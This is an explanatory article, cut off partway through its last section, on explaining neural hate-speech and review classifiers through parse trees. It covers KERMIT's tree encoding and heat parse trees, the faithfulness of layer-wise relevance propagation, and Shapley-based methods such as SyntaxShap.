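# Explaining neural text classifiers through syntax, and whether the explanations are faithful

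## Text classifiers, parse trees and the idea of a faithful explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Many are neural networks with a hundred million or more adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made a particular decision. Researchers have therefore developed methods to identify the part of the text that influenced the decision. Most of these methods mark words, but some mark parts of the sentence's grammatical structure, since a decision may depend on how the words combine as well as on which words occur.

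The grammar comes from a parse tree, a diagram of how a sentence fits together. The two common kinds are dependency trees, which link words to other words, and constituency trees, which nest words inside phrases. The main systems in the hate speech work, KERMIT and its descendant KERM-HATE, use constituency trees, so their results are not evidence about dependency trees.

### From a sentence to a label

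Many of these classifiers contain BERT, a transformer, which is a type of network that builds a description of each word by repeatedly mixing in information from the others. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the network on English Wikipedia and a collection of books by hiding some of the words and having it guess them, which needs no labels. A second, much shorter stage of training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, turns the network into a classifier.

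A tokenizer splits a sentence such as "Max is an African boy" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds a special classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, so the five words become seven tokens if none of them is split. The network then replaces each token with a vector of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the sequence.

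The vectors then pass through twelve layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. From every token's vector the layer computes three more: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score for the pair. A function called softmax turns a token's raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and they set how much of each token's value goes into the mix. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, write the whole step as

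$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Every token can draw on every other, to its left or its right. Each layer runs twelve of these computations, or heads, in parallel. For seven tokens that comes to 144 tables of 49 weights each: 7,056 attention weights for a five-word sentence.

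After the last layer the classifier keeps only the vector at the CLS position, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies softmax again:

$$y = \text{softmax}(h_{\text{CLS}}\,W)$$

The output $y$ is one probability per label. With three labels, $W$ holds 768 × 3 = 2,304 numbers, and these are the only new ones that fine-tuning introduces. Devlin and colleagues also adjust all 110 million of the original parameters at this stage, though Jurafsky and Martin report that changing the last few layers is often enough. (They describe prompting a general-purpose language model as the more common route to a label today. The research on parse-tree explanations has mostly dealt with fine-tuned models.)

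The final multiplication is easy to inspect, but this doesn't help much because its 768 inputs do not correspond to words. By the twelfth layer, the vector at the position of "boy" includes information from "African", and the CLS vector has taken in information from every word at each of the twelve layers. Working out how much "African" counted requires a further method, and different methods can give different answers.

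### One sentence, two trees

Here is the same sentence as a dependency tree, with the relation names of Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that covers more than 100 languages:

```
boy
├── Max       nsubj  (subject)
├── is        cop    (linking verb)
├── an        det    (determiner)
└── African   amod   (adjective modifying a noun)
```

And as a constituency tree:

```
S
├── NP
│   └── NNP   Max
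└── VP
    ├── VBZ   is
    └── NP
        ├── DT    an
        ├── JJ    African
        └── NN    boy
```

In the dependency tree, a labelled link attaches every word except the root to exactly one other word, its head. For sentences with "to be", the scheme's convention is to make the root the word that describes the subject, here "boy", and to treat the verb as only connecting the two. In the constituency tree, S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, and the labels next to the words give their parts of speech. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, derive such trees from rewriting rules: a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a verb phrase may consist of a verb and a noun phrase, and so on down to the words.

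The choice of tree limits what an explanation can score. The constituency tree has a node for "an African boy", so a method can score that phrase as a unit. The dependency tree has no such node, but it has a link marking "African" as a modifier of "boy". A method can score that link, which has no separate place in the constituency tree. The dependency tree also shows the subject relation explicitly, while in the constituency tree a reader has to infer it from position, since the subject is the noun phrase directly under S. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, give this directness as an important reason why dependency grammars are now the more common kind in language processing. A verb's arguments attach directly to it in a dependency tree, but can be several levels away from it in a phrase-structure tree.

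Neither tree contains any information about what the words mean. Replace "African" with "American" and both diagrams keep their shape, with one word different.

Both also come from a parser, which can be wrong. In "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", the grammar allows the last three words to attach to either the elephant or the shooting. The parser has to pick one tree before the classifier runs. An explanation drawn on that tree inherits the choice, and errors are more likely with tweets, which are much messier than textbook sentences.

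### Trigger words, identity terms and harmless posts

In *Syntax and prejudice*, Mastromattei et al. (2022) built KERM-HATE by joining KERMIT, which encodes a constituency tree, to BERT. Their classifier labelled "Max is an African boy" as offensive language and "Max is an American boy" as neither hateful nor offensive.

"African" is here an identity term, a word that names a social group. It is also acting as a trigger word, which pushes the classifier towards a label largely regardless of context. A classifier can learn this association without anyone intending it. Suppose a training set contains 100 tweets with the word "African", and annotators marked 80 of them as offensive because people hostile to Africans wrote most of them. Raising the offensive score whenever the word appears will then reduce the training error, because the offensive tweets outnumber the 20 harmless ones. *Harm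 Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence on moderation systems and traces this finding to work from 2018, which showed that identity terms become false signals of toxicity when they are over-represented among abusive training examples.

Words that don't name any group can still mislead a classifier. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested paired phrases on Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company that scores text for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%, although the second phrase means the same thing and is not an insult to speakers of African American English, a dialect common among but not exclusive to African Americans.

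To measure the effect, Sap and colleagues took two large sets of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The first set was about 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected in 2017, and KERM-HATE was also trained on it. In this set, the estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the set wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The problem was not visible in the accuracy figures, which were higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because annotators had marked so many of those tweets as offensive that flagging nearly everything was usually counted as correct.

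The labels were therefore partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, their average rating of how offensive it could be to anyone dropped from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. One weakness is that the dialect estimates are guesses from word choice. But the pattern also held for tweets by people who had reported their own race, where the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors as offensive.

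That result is old, as are the models, but the problem has persisted. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier. On average, it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic than text in standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". These ratios don't measure how many harmless posts a platform would remove, which depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Ghimire considers this seemingly neutral policy choice the more worrying harm.

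An auditor can find errors of this sort by counting them, without an explanation method. Such counts are enough to apply one definition of unintended bias from the 2018 work, under which a model is biased if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. Mastromattei et al. instead define a model as prejudiced when it reaches decisions by overusing identity terms. A model could do that and still give the correct label, so counting errors would not reveal it. Applying their definition requires an accurate account of what went into each decision.

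### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision computed after the model is trained, without rebuilding it. It usually takes the form of an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. These scores can be shown by colouring the words, which gives a heat-map, or the nodes of a constituency tree, which gives a heat parse tree like those KERM-HATE produces. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that most explanation methods are post-hoc and that their explanations may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction.

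In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to detect toxic comments on news sites. Accuracy on 4,000 test comments was 94%, but 118 of the 314 comments that the model flagged were harmless by the dataset's own labels. They then applied two popular attribution methods. Shapley Additive Explanations, which uses a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing credit among players, tended to attribute a false alarm to a single swear word or political term. Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each token along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input, spread the credit more widely. For one comment that the model correctly classified as non-toxic, the highest scores were for "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165).

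It is hard to see why "to" would count in favour of a comment being harmless. As Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) explain in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, when an explanation looks wrong, the model may really work in that strange way, or the model may be fine and the explanation inaccurate. We cannot tell which from the scores alone, and the same doubt applies to scores that look right. Dhara and Sheth inspected their cases by eye rather than running automated tests, so their diagnosis of single trigger words is plausible, but only as reliable as the attributions behind it.

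### Convincing is not the same as accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this distinction the form that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other.

Their example is an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will make better decisions because they learn to trust the classifier when the highlighting looks sensible. The system is useful, and it looks convincing when the classifier is correct, but it is entirely unfaithful because the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with what the classifier computed.

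Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and co-workers deliberately trained a model to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to make predictions. A user who checked the attention weights would wrongly conclude that gender played no part. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction of reoffending next to an explanation and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

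Several common ways of checking an explanation don't test whether it is faithful to the model. Asking people whether a heat-map looks right measures plausibility, and so does comparing the heat-map with the words that people marked as their own reasons. An explanation that copied those words would get a perfect score even if it had no connection to the model. Designing a system with interpretable parts doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other, and this applies to KERM-HATE, which has the parse tree built into its architecture.

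They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is much smaller than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. It is therefore too easy to reject a method as unfaithful by finding one counterexample. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### What must be true of the model

An attribution can be tested by treating it as a prediction about the model. If the heat-map for "Max is an African boy" marks "African" as the most important word, then deleting or replacing "African" should change the classifier's output more than deleting or replacing "an" does. If the output doesn't change, the heat-map is wrong, even if it looks sensible. Two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, build on this idea.

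Scoring words separately assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. But the parts may interact. If "African" and "boy" raise the offensive score only when they occur together, deleting either one removes the whole effect, and no division of credit between the two words describes what happened. This is the best argument for explaining decisions through grammar, because a score on the phrase "an African boy" can represent a joint effect that separate word scores cannot.

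Looking inside the network does not replace such tests because, as Lyu and colleagues stress, a model does not necessarily use the information it encodes. Language models encode tense and number even when these are irrelevant to the labels they were trained to predict. Finding a sentence's grammar in BERT's vectors would therefore not show whether the label depended on it. Testing outputs also has limits, since two classifiers could agree on every input and still need different explanations. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that return the same list by different steps.

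For KERM-HATE, replacing "African" with "American" changed the label, which shows, without the heat parse tree, that the choice of that word mattered in that sentence. But the swap leaves the grammar unchanged, so it cannot test the further claim that a *phrase* mattered. Testing that claim requires keeping the words, breaking up the phrase, and checking whether the output changes. If it does not, the output depended on the words rather than their grouping, and the coloured phrase only marks where their influence appeared in the diagram.

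## How KERMIT computes relevance on a parse tree

KERMIT uses a fixed, untrained procedure to turn a sentence's constituency tree into a vector of 4,000 numbers. A classifier takes this vector as input together with BERT's CLS vector for the same sentence. Because the procedure is not learned, a program can trace the label back through the 4,000 numbers to the tree and colour each node by how much it contributed. *KERMIT* (Zanzotto, Santilli et al., 2020) introduced both the encoder and KERMITviz, the program that draws these coloured trees, called heat parse trees.

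### Counting pieces of tree

The K in KERMIT stands for "kernel". A tree kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two parse trees by counting the subtrees they share. This is equivalent to giving each tree a list with one entry for every possible subtree, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the results. These lists would be far too long to store, so the kernel computes the total recursively, which leaves no list for a neural network to take as input.

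In *Distributed Tree Kernels*, Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete (2012) compress the long list into a few thousand numbers. They assign every subtree a random direction in a space with that many dimensions, and represent a tree by the sum of its subtrees' directions. Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular, so the sum retains some information about each subtree. KERMIT's encoder is a version of this method.

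A subtree can start at any node and stop at any node, but if it includes one child of a node it must include all of them. Take the noun phrase "the chef", with A for article and N for noun:

```
NP
├── A   the
└── N   chef
```

This tree has 11 subtrees under Zanzotto and colleagues' definition. The last column shows each subtree's weight in KERMIT, which is lower for larger subtrees.

| Nodes | Subtrees | Weight of each |
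|---|---|---|
| 1 | NP; A; N; the; chef | 0.632 |
| 2 | A(the); N(chef) | 0.400 |
| 3 | NP(A, N) | 0.253 |
| 4 | NP(A(the), N); NP(A, N(chef)) | 0.160 |
| 5 | NP(A(the), N(chef)) | 0.101 |

The sources differ slightly on which subtrees count. An illustration in the KERMIT paper starts no subtrees at bare words, which would leave 9, and the original tree kernels required each subtree to have at least two nodes, which would leave 6. The code documentation, *KERMIT V2.0*, allows a subtree to start at any node, which fits the count of 11.

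### Building the vector

Each label, whether a category such as NP or a word such as "chef", gets a fixed vector of 4,000 random numbers, scaled to a length of about 1. The overlap between two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A vector's overlap with itself is about 1. The overlap between the vectors of two different labels is random and close to zero, typically about 0.016 (1/√4000) above or below it.

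To represent a subtree with several nodes, KERMIT combines their vectors by shuffled circular convolution. Ordinary circular convolution produces a new vector of the same length from two old ones:

$$(a * b)_j = \sum_k a_k\, b_{(j-k)\bmod d}$$

For example, convolving (1, 0, 2) with (3, 1, 0) gives (5, 1, 6). Convolving them in the opposite order gives the same result, but order matters in grammar, so KERMIT first permutes the entries of the second vector. If the permutation swaps the first two entries, the result is (7, 3, 2) in one order and (2, 3, 7) in the other. With random vectors of 4,000 entries, the vector for "A above the" is also nearly perpendicular to those for "A" and "the", which gives it a direction of its own.

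The encoder then works through the tree. Write $r$ for the vector of a node's label, $t_1,\dots,t_k$ for its children and $\otimes$ for the shuffled convolution. For a word, the encoder computes $\Upsilon = \sqrt{\lambda}\,r$. For any other node it computes

$$\Upsilon(t)=\sqrt{\lambda}\,\big(r + r\otimes\Upsilon(t_1)\otimes\cdots\otimes\Upsilon(t_k)\big)$$

and the vector for the whole sentence, $y$, is the sum of $\Upsilon$ over all nodes. At the node A in the example, the formula gives $\sqrt{\lambda}\,A + \lambda\,(A\otimes the)$, which is one term for each of the two subtrees that start there. Multiplying out the formula at NP gives five terms. With two more at N and one for each word, the total is 11, each with the weight in the table.

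The recursion visits each node once, but the number of subtrees grows much faster than the number of nodes. "Max is an African boy", the sentence that KERM-HATE labelled offensive, has 14 nodes and 104 subtrees. The restaurant review "The boba drink was terrible, but the shaved ice was good", which Zanzotto and colleagues use to demonstrate KERMITviz, has about 33,000 subtrees on a standard parse.

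The decay factor $\lambda$ limits these numbers. KERMIT sets it to 0.4, a common value in earlier work, so each additional node multiplies a subtree's weight by √0.4, or about 0.632. Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete measured how well the compressed trees reproduce the exact kernel, using 8,192 dimensions and two collections of sentences. The rank correlations were 0.989 and 0.961 with $\lambda$ at 0.4, but 0.107 and 0.000 without decay ($\lambda$ = 1), because too many large subtrees shared the same dimensions.

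### What the vector contains

KERMIT's claim to be interpretable rests on a rewriting of the encoder as

$$y = Wx$$

Here $x$ is the long list, with a weight for each subtree that occurs and zeros elsewhere, and $W$ has one column of 4,000 numbers per subtree. The program never builds the whole of $W$, but it can compute any column when needed. No comparable equation exists for BERT's vectors, whose numbers get their meaning from training.

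The equation gives every subtree a known direction, but a subtree may not be recoverable from $y$ because the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Zanzotto and Dell'Arciprete say that the ideal way of combining vectors "cannot exist", and in their tests the stray overlaps became more variable as more vectors went into each combination. Even in the five-word sentence "Max is an African boy", these overlaps can hide a phrase. The complete phrase "an African boy" has seven nodes and a weight of 0.040, while its stray overlaps with the sentence's other subtrees typically add up to about 0.044. Someone looking up the phrase in $y$ by its direction could not reliably tell whether it was there. The classifier can do better than this simple lookup because training may find directions with less interference.

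The single nodes (five words and nine grammatical labels) account for 83% of the vector's squared length for this sentence. Much of what KERMIT encodes is therefore a list of the words and labels that occur, though the KERMIT paper describes it as an encoder of syntax.

### The join with BERT

The 4,000 numbers go through a multi-layer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. Zanzotto and colleagues tried a funnel that narrows to 300 and then 200 units, a diamond that widens to 8,000 and returns to 4,000, and a version with no perceptron at all. They then placed the result, $z$, end to end with the CLS vector and multiplied the combined vector by a matrix to get a score for each label. Leaving aside a constant, this is the same as adding two separate scores:

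$$\text{score} = z\,W_1 + h_{\text{CLS}}\,W_2$$

The first term comes from the parse tree and the second comes from BERT.

### From the label back to the tree

KERMITviz starts its backward pass with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed for image classifiers. The score for a label is the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of strength $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, its share is

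$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The central principle of LRP is that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. If a unit has a relevance of 2 because one input contributed 5 and another −3, the inputs get relevances of 5 and −3, which still add up to 2. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers, where positive relevance marks an input as evidence for a label and negative relevance as evidence against it.

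In KERMITviz, LRP goes back through the perceptron as far as the 4,000 numbers and gives a vector $y_{\text{LRP}}$. The program then multiplies by $W$ transposed:

$$x_{\text{LRP}} = W^{\top} y_{\text{LRP}}$$

Each subtree's score is the overlap between $y_{\text{LRP}}$ and that subtree's direction. A node's value is the sum of the scores of all the subtrees that contain it. These sums set the colours and sizes in the heat parse tree.

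### Some nodes start with an advantage

The last step can make the display show differences between nodes even when all subtrees are equally relevant, because some nodes appear in more subtrees than others. Suppose each of the 11 subtrees of "the chef" has a relevance score of 1. A and N each appear in six subtrees, so they each get 6. NP gets 5 and each word gets 4.

The gaps widen in longer sentences. The table gives the corresponding counts for "Max is an African boy". The last column shows the values if each subtree's relevance instead equals its weight in the encoder.

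| Node | Subtrees containing it (of 104) | Total if relevance equals weight |
|---|---|---|
| NP over "an African boy" | 81 | 2.90 |
| VP | 76 | 2.72 |
| JJ above "African" | 74 | 2.55 |
| NP over "Max" | 60 | 2.50 |
| S | 58 | 1.85 |
| NNP above "Max" | 42 | 2.30 |
| "African" | 38 | 1.62 |
| "Max" | 22 | 1.53 |

If every subtree were equally relevant, "African" would get nearly twice the value of "Max" because of where it sits in the tree. The decay factor would almost remove that difference, but the label above a word would still get about one and a half times as much as the word. A reader who sees a higher value on JJ than on "African" might conclude that the grammatical category mattered more than the word, but the arithmetic alone would produce that difference. Zanzotto and colleagues do not divide each node's value by the number of subtrees that contain it, which would be an easy correction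 for the equal-relevance case.

Summing also makes it impossible to tell whether the classifier responded to a phrase as a whole or to its parts separately. If the combination NP(DT, JJ, NN) has a relevance of 1, each of its four nodes gets 1. The nodes get the same values if each of the four labels has a relevance of 1 on its own and the combination has none, so the two coloured trees are identical. The subtree scores in $x_{\text{LRP}}$ differ between the two cases, so a ranked list of subtrees would be more informative than the coloured tree.

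Similarly, heat on a phrase node can come from the words under it rather than from grammar. Words are leaves of the tree, and many of the subtrees that contain a given NP also contain one or more of its words. A classifier that had learned to respond to "African" in the subtree NP(DT, JJ(African), NN) would heat NP, DT, JJ and NN as well as the word, even if the word appeared in that subtree only because adjectives usually come in noun phrases.

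### A gap in the published formula

LRP and the multiplication by $W^{\top}$ do not obviously fit together. Take a toy version with four dimensions instead of 4,000, a single subtree with direction (½, ½, −½, −½) and a weight of 1, and a classifier whose weights are the same four numbers. The score is 1, and the subtree is the only reason for it. LRP gives each of the four entries a relevance of ¼, because each contributed ½ × ½ or −½ × −½. Multiplying these relevances by the subtree's direction gives

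$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0$$

The subtree that caused the whole score receives zero relevance. With 4,000 random entries, it typically receives about 0.001 when it should receive 1. The pattern of plus and minus signs identifies the subtree, but the relevances do not preserve that pattern. Applying Bach and colleagues' rule to the step $y = Wx$ would give the correct relevance, since the ¼ from each entry would go back to the only subtree that produced it.

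This would not matter if $y_{\text{LRP}}$ held something else, such as how much the score changes per unit of each entry. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ would then correctly give each subtree's effect per unit of weight. Zanzotto and colleagues describe the step only as "a sort of inverted function" of the perceptron and do not name an LRP rule, so the paper does not establish what $y_{\text{LRP}}$ holds.

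The published backward formula also omits the decay weights, which shrink large subtrees almost to nothing in the forward pass, because these weights belong to $x$ and not to $W$. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 1, the value at which the compressed trees stopped resembling the exact kernel. In the boba drink review, 16,386 subtrees contain the word "but". Suppose the classifier responds to exactly one of them, which correctly gets a score of 1. Each of the others gets a stray score of about 0.016, either positive or negative, and together they typically add noise of about 2 at that node, twice the signal. *KERMIT V2.0* includes a function that returns a subtree's vector together with its weight, so the released program may well restore the weights. If it does, this noise almost disappears.

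### BERT's share of the decision

A heat parse tree covers only the first term of the score, which comes from the parse tree. Ranaldi, Fallucchi and colleagues (2022) say in *KERMITviz* that they freeze the transformer during the backward pass because the analysis is "purely syntactic". They use a separate attention display for the transformer.

This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know why the model chose a label. Suppose BERT adds 3.0 to the score for "offensive" and the parse tree adds 0.2. The heat parse tree shows only where the 0.2 came from. Ranaldi and colleagues colour node values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (red), so the reader cannot see that the whole tree accounts for a small part of the decision. The scale also has no negative values, so it cannot show which nodes count as evidence against a label. The contributions of BERT and the parse tree would be easy to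 report separately, because the model adds them together to get the score.

Explaining BERT's term in full is harder because the basic LRP rules were not designed for attention, which multiplies activations by one another. Ali and co-workers published LRP rules for transformers in 2022, and Achtibat and co-workers published AttnLRP in 2024. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score individual tokens. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP inside language models to estimate the effect of swapping one component's activation for its value on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as a closer approximation to real swaps than the ordinary gradient method. Someone building KERMIT today could use these newer rules to carry relevance back through both branches.

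### How reliable LRP is

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. They point out that conserving relevance does not make the result unique or even meaningful. In the earlier example, with contributions of 5 and −3, one could also divide the total of 2 in proportion to absolute size. The inputs would then get 1.25 and 0.75, which conserves the total but counts the second input as evidence for the label when it is evidence against it.

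Some widely used variants have a worse fault. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a rule that passes back only positive contributions. They randomised the last layer of image classifiers, which changes the output, and found that the heat-maps hardly changed apart from an occasional reversal of sign. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the explanation for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles Spaniel". This happens because the rule multiplies together one table of non-negative numbers per layer. With more layers, the result points in nearly the same direction whatever the starting values, so the explanation hardly depends on the last layer and cannot show why the classifier chose one label over another.

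The theorem from Sixt and colleagues also applies to fully connected layers like those in KERMIT's perceptron. The four-layer diamond version would be more exposed to the problem than the two-layer funnel, though both are far shallower than the image networks. The basic rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to signed contributions, does not have this fault. They note that in simple networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by the gradient, the output's sensitivity to that input. The KERMIT paper does not name the rule that KERMITviz uses, so it is unclear how much of this criticism applies.

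LRP can do well when researchers choose its rules by testing. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared explanation methods on three models of gene activity, two of them built on language models. It chose the LRP rules for each architecture by masking the genes LRP ranked highest and measuring the effect. It ranked the genes on one set of cells and ran the masking test on another. LRP was the most faithful method for all three models. This result is from biology and doesn't transfer to parse trees, but a similar test would have been possible for KERMIT.

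*Pat-in-the-Loop* (Onorati, Tommasino and colleagues, 2020), whose team overlaps with KERMIT's, draws heat parse trees without LRP. It runs the network once for each subtree, with only that subtree in the syntactic input, and adds up the outputs. This measures the network's responses directly, but a non-linear network's responses to isolated subtrees need not add up to its response to the whole sentence. The network also has a second input, based on word vectors, which stays in place for every run, so any output the word vectors produce by themselves is added again for each subtree. If that output were 0.5, then in "the chef", with the paper's two-node minimum for subtrees, A and N would each get 2.5 from the word vectors alone, NP would get 2.0 and each word 1.5. The display would then actually include the uniform case from the worked example.

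### What the authors tested

Most of the evidence in the KERMIT paper concerns accuracy. Zanzotto and colleagues used four classification tasks, training on 11% of the usual data and keeping BERT's own parameters fixed. The figures are accuracy percentages averaged over five runs.

| Task | BERT | KERMIT alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 79.21 | 85.91 | 87.58 |
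| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 42.90 | 49.58 | 52.02 |
| DBPedia, 14 topics | 97.11 | 69.10 | 97.73 |
| AGNews, 4 topics | 82.88 | 25.23 | 77.02 |

Adding the parse tree helped on three tasks, and the pattern was the same with XLNet, another transformer. When the researchers also trained BERT's layers, the combined model still beat BERT alone on both Yelp tasks, but the gap narrowed once training reached BERT's middle layers.

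These gains are real, but it is unclear how much of them comes from grammar. KERMIT's vector includes the words, and a fresh classifier trained on words might well beat a frozen BERT at telling good reviews from bad ones. The paper does not report an obvious control, an encoder that keeps the words but drops the structure. Its shuffled-word test changed BERT's input but left KERMIT's trees intact.

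The AGNews accuracy of 25.23% is about what guessing would achieve with four equally common topics. Zanzotto and colleagues explain that this task depends on words and not on syntax. That can't be the full explanation, because an encoder that includes the words should do much better than chance on such a task. Something else probably went wrong in training.

Accuracy would not show whether the heat parse trees are faithful. The evidence on that comes from two Yelp reviews containing "but". The boba drink review is rated 3 stars, and "Unique food, great atmosphere, pricey but worth a trip for special occasions" is rated 4. Zanzotto and colleagues argue that "but" reverses the direction of the 3-star review and makes no difference to the 4-star one. In the heat parse trees, "but" and its surrounding structure were hot in the 3-star review and cold in the 4-star one. The output of BERTviz, which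 draws attention weights as lines between words, was harder to read. The researchers conclude that KERMITviz offers a "clear causal relation" between the information used and the decision.

The evidence is much too weak to support that claim. The authors judged the trees against their own understanding of the sentences, which tests whether the trees are plausible. A causal claim would need at least one intervention, and they report none. For example, they could have replaced "but" with "and" and checked whether the predicted rating changed more in the boba drink review. The comparison with BERTviz is also uneven, because the two displays cover different branches of the model and attention weights are not scores for a label.

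The position of "but" in the tree also tends to raise its relevance. In the boba drink review, it belongs to 16,386 subtrees, compared with 9,239 each for "terrible" and "good", so if every subtree had equal relevance, "but" would be much hotter than the words that carry the opinion. This does not explain why "but" was cold in the 4-star review, where on a plausible parse it again belongs to about half of all subtrees. The contrast between the trees may therefore reflect something the classifier learned, but two hand-picked sentences can't establish this. Ranaldi and colleagues again used a pair of sentences with "but" two years later and added no quantitative test.

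Onorati and colleagues came closer to an intervention. One of them studied heat parse trees for questions a classifier got wrong, wrote six rules as subtrees, and retrained the network with the rules built in. The rules were meant to improve two of the six question types. On 500 test questions, each of those two types gained one correct answer, but the total stayed at 464. They call this a pilot study and acknowledge that they used one small dataset and did not test the rules separately. Retraining the network without any rules might also have produced changes this small.

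## Explanations built on dependency relations and word groups

KERMIT can score pieces of a parse tree because the tree is one of its inputs. Most classifiers, including plain BERT, receive only the words. To explain such a classifier through syntax, a researcher can parse the sentence separately, use the tree to choose which groups of words to give the model, and compute the scores from how the output changes for each group. This method works on almost any model, but the model may not use anything like the tree.

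### Dividing the credit for a score

Many of these methods start from the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are words and the payoff is the score for a label. Let $N$ be the words of the text and $v(S)$ the score when the model sees only the words in $S$. The Shapley value of word $a$, in the notation of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, is

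$$\phi(a)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{a\}}\frac{(|N|-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S)\big)$$

Take "send them home", which Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues (2018), in *'The Enemy Among Us'*, use as an example of hateful text without a hateful word. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for "hateful":

| Words the model sees | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| send | 0 |
| them | 12 |
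| home | 0 |
| send them | 30 |
| send home | 0 |
| them home | 12 |
| send them home | 60 |

Adding "them" raises the score by 12 if no other word is present, by 30 if only "send" is present, by 12 if only "home" is, and by 60 if both are. The formula weights these increases by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the shares of the six possible orders of adding the words in which each case occurs. The value of "them" is therefore 4 + 5 + 2 + 20 = 31. The same calculation gives 19 for "send" and 10 for "home", and the three values add up to 60.

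The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the full score, interchangeable words get equal shares, a word that always adds the same amount gets that amount, and if two scoring functions are added together, so are the shares. None of these properties reveals which words worked together. Scored separately, the three words total 12, so the other 48 points come from combinations of words, and the formula divides those points among the individual words.

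Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because each additional word doubles the number of groups. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of groups. Many of those groups are fragments such as "them home", unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may reveal little about how it processes whole sentences.

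### Choosing the groups by dependency level

In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) use a dependency tree to reduce the number of groups. They built the method for next-word prediction rather than classification. It estimates how much a word in the beginning of a sentence, such as "husband", contributed to the probability of the predicted next word, such as "wife". The arithmetic is the same for the probability of a label, so "send them home" can still serve as the example.

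Mumuni and Mumuni describe the groups as following paths in the dependency tree, and a diagram in the SyntaxShap paper also shows them this way. The formal definition uses levels instead. The root is at level 1, the words that depend on it are at level 2, and so on. An allowed group contains every word above a certain level, plus any selection of the words at that level. A word's score is the average change when it joins each allowed group that has no words from deeper levels.

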